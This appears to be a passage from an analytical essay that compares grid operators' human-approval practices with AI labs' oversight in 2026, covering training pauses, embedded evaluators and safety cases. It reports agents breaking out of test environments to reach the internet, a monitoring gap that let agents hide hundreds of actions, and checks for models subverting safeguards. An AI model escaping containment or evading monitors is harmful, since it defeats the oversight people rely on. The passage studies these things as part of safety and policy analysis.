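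Each new model needs fresh tests, so frequent releases make oversight expensive, which strengthens the competition argument. But OpenAI did hold the model back. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. This is the commercial incentive Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The lack of rivals matters more. PJM can't lose its region to a neighbour whose dispatchers approve targets faster, so its decision to keep human approval is weak evidence about companies that compete. Companies that bid into Australia's electricity market do compete, and battery owners there have handed bidding to software. The comparison is imperfect because a bad bid mostly hurts the company that made it, while a bad dispatch can affect millions of people. Still, bidding is the closest thing in the electricity industry to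 a race between AI companies, and it supports the argument that competition pushes companies to give up human approval.

Grid operators also answer to a regulator that can refuse a change. PJM needed FERC's approval to change how it set prices. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice among the requirements its governance framework addresses. Neither requires a company to get a government's permission before starting a training run.

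A regulator would also need something to measure. Anyone can read a grid's frequency from an ordinary socket, but AI has no equivalent. OpenAI has suggested combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also says outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

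Human control of AI has an advantage over grid control in that a company can stop a training run to improve its safeguards without cutting off anyone's electricity, whereas an operator can't switch off a grid for two weeks to do the same. Stopping a run would lose the company time, money and perhaps its lead over rivals.

The difference between grids and AI that is hardest to dismiss is that AI can help write the rules. In Texas, people kept deciding what a missing megawatt of reserve was worth because the optimizer could not choose the number. A language model can propose such a number, write the justification and draft the instructions for the software that monitors other models. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. People might still sign every rule but depend on AI for the reasons behind it. Grid history therefore supports a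 forecast that people will stop approving fast, repetitive actions, but not that they will keep control of the rules, because no grid operator has worked with software that could write them.

### Training pauses

In the second half of 2026, the two companies also added or restored several slow layers.

| Slow layer | What triggered it | How long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
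| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | A security incident, and signs of dangerous cyber abilities in a coming model | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Over |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | In force, with training due to start in January |
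| METR team at Anthropic | Anthropic's pledge in September | Since October | Under way |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Altman's pledge in September, after the incidents | Six weeks to four months for the pilots with a stated length | Under way |
| Safety cases at OpenAI | The same incidents | Meant to be permanent | Introduced, with details still developing |

No law required any of these. The evaluators also help both companies meet commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September.

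The summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It covered only models that OpenAI intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued and that the largest planned ones were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

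During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the environments meant to contain them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The pause gave engineers time to find faults that earlier checks had missed.

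On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

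*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but 12 to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes every slow layer impossible. But they are too short to show that a company can keep a slow layer for years, and both companies started from strong positions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both companies now want shared rules, which suggests they believe careful companies can lose to competitors, although established companies may also welcome rules that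 burden newcomers.

Another new delay directly limits how fast AI can help build AI. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A fixed wait is easy to check, but its value depends on what people do during it.

The faster checks have kept moving to software, as they did with Anthropic's auto mode. OpenAI's expanded monitoring relies on classifiers and automated investigators, with people called in for serious alerts. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company was willing to devote considerable computing power to oversight, but mostly to a kind that works without pausing the models until a person responds.

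### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators work over weeks or months. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model design details.

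OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, is less like an auditor than the others because it studies the internal workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

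Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that it falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

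Publishing terms matter as much as access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI agreed to all this under pressure. California sued the company the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro also writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement it quotes mentions only that the programme supports the company's commitments under the accord.

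Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents. In earlier work, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

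PJM's independent market monitor also reviews decisions it has no power to make, but it works continuously and reports to a regulator that can act on its findings. A six-week pilot can reveal a fault in one set of tests, but OpenAI could change those tests the week after the pilot ends.

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer divides a broad claim, such as "this model will not undermine its safeguards", into narrower ones and provides evidence for each.

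In its work at OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These parts depend on each other. If monitors can't detect such reasoning, the absence of known attempts is weak evidence that there were none.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before reinforcement learning on frontier models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the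 time (1 − 0.5³). The real figure would be lower, because managers at the same company who read the same document do not judge independently.

The proposal would also pause a training run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. PJM's abandoned plan for automatic approval had the opposite default. A grid needs new targets whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a run can stop. But an engineer can acknowledge an alert in a moment, without understanding what went wrong.

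The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither internal use nor public release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI now also requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases, but its own managers and board committee still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

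Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy new frontier models, and would let regulators block what they consider too dangerous. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, but they do not say who would enforce this. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. NERC also began as an industry body with voluntary standards.
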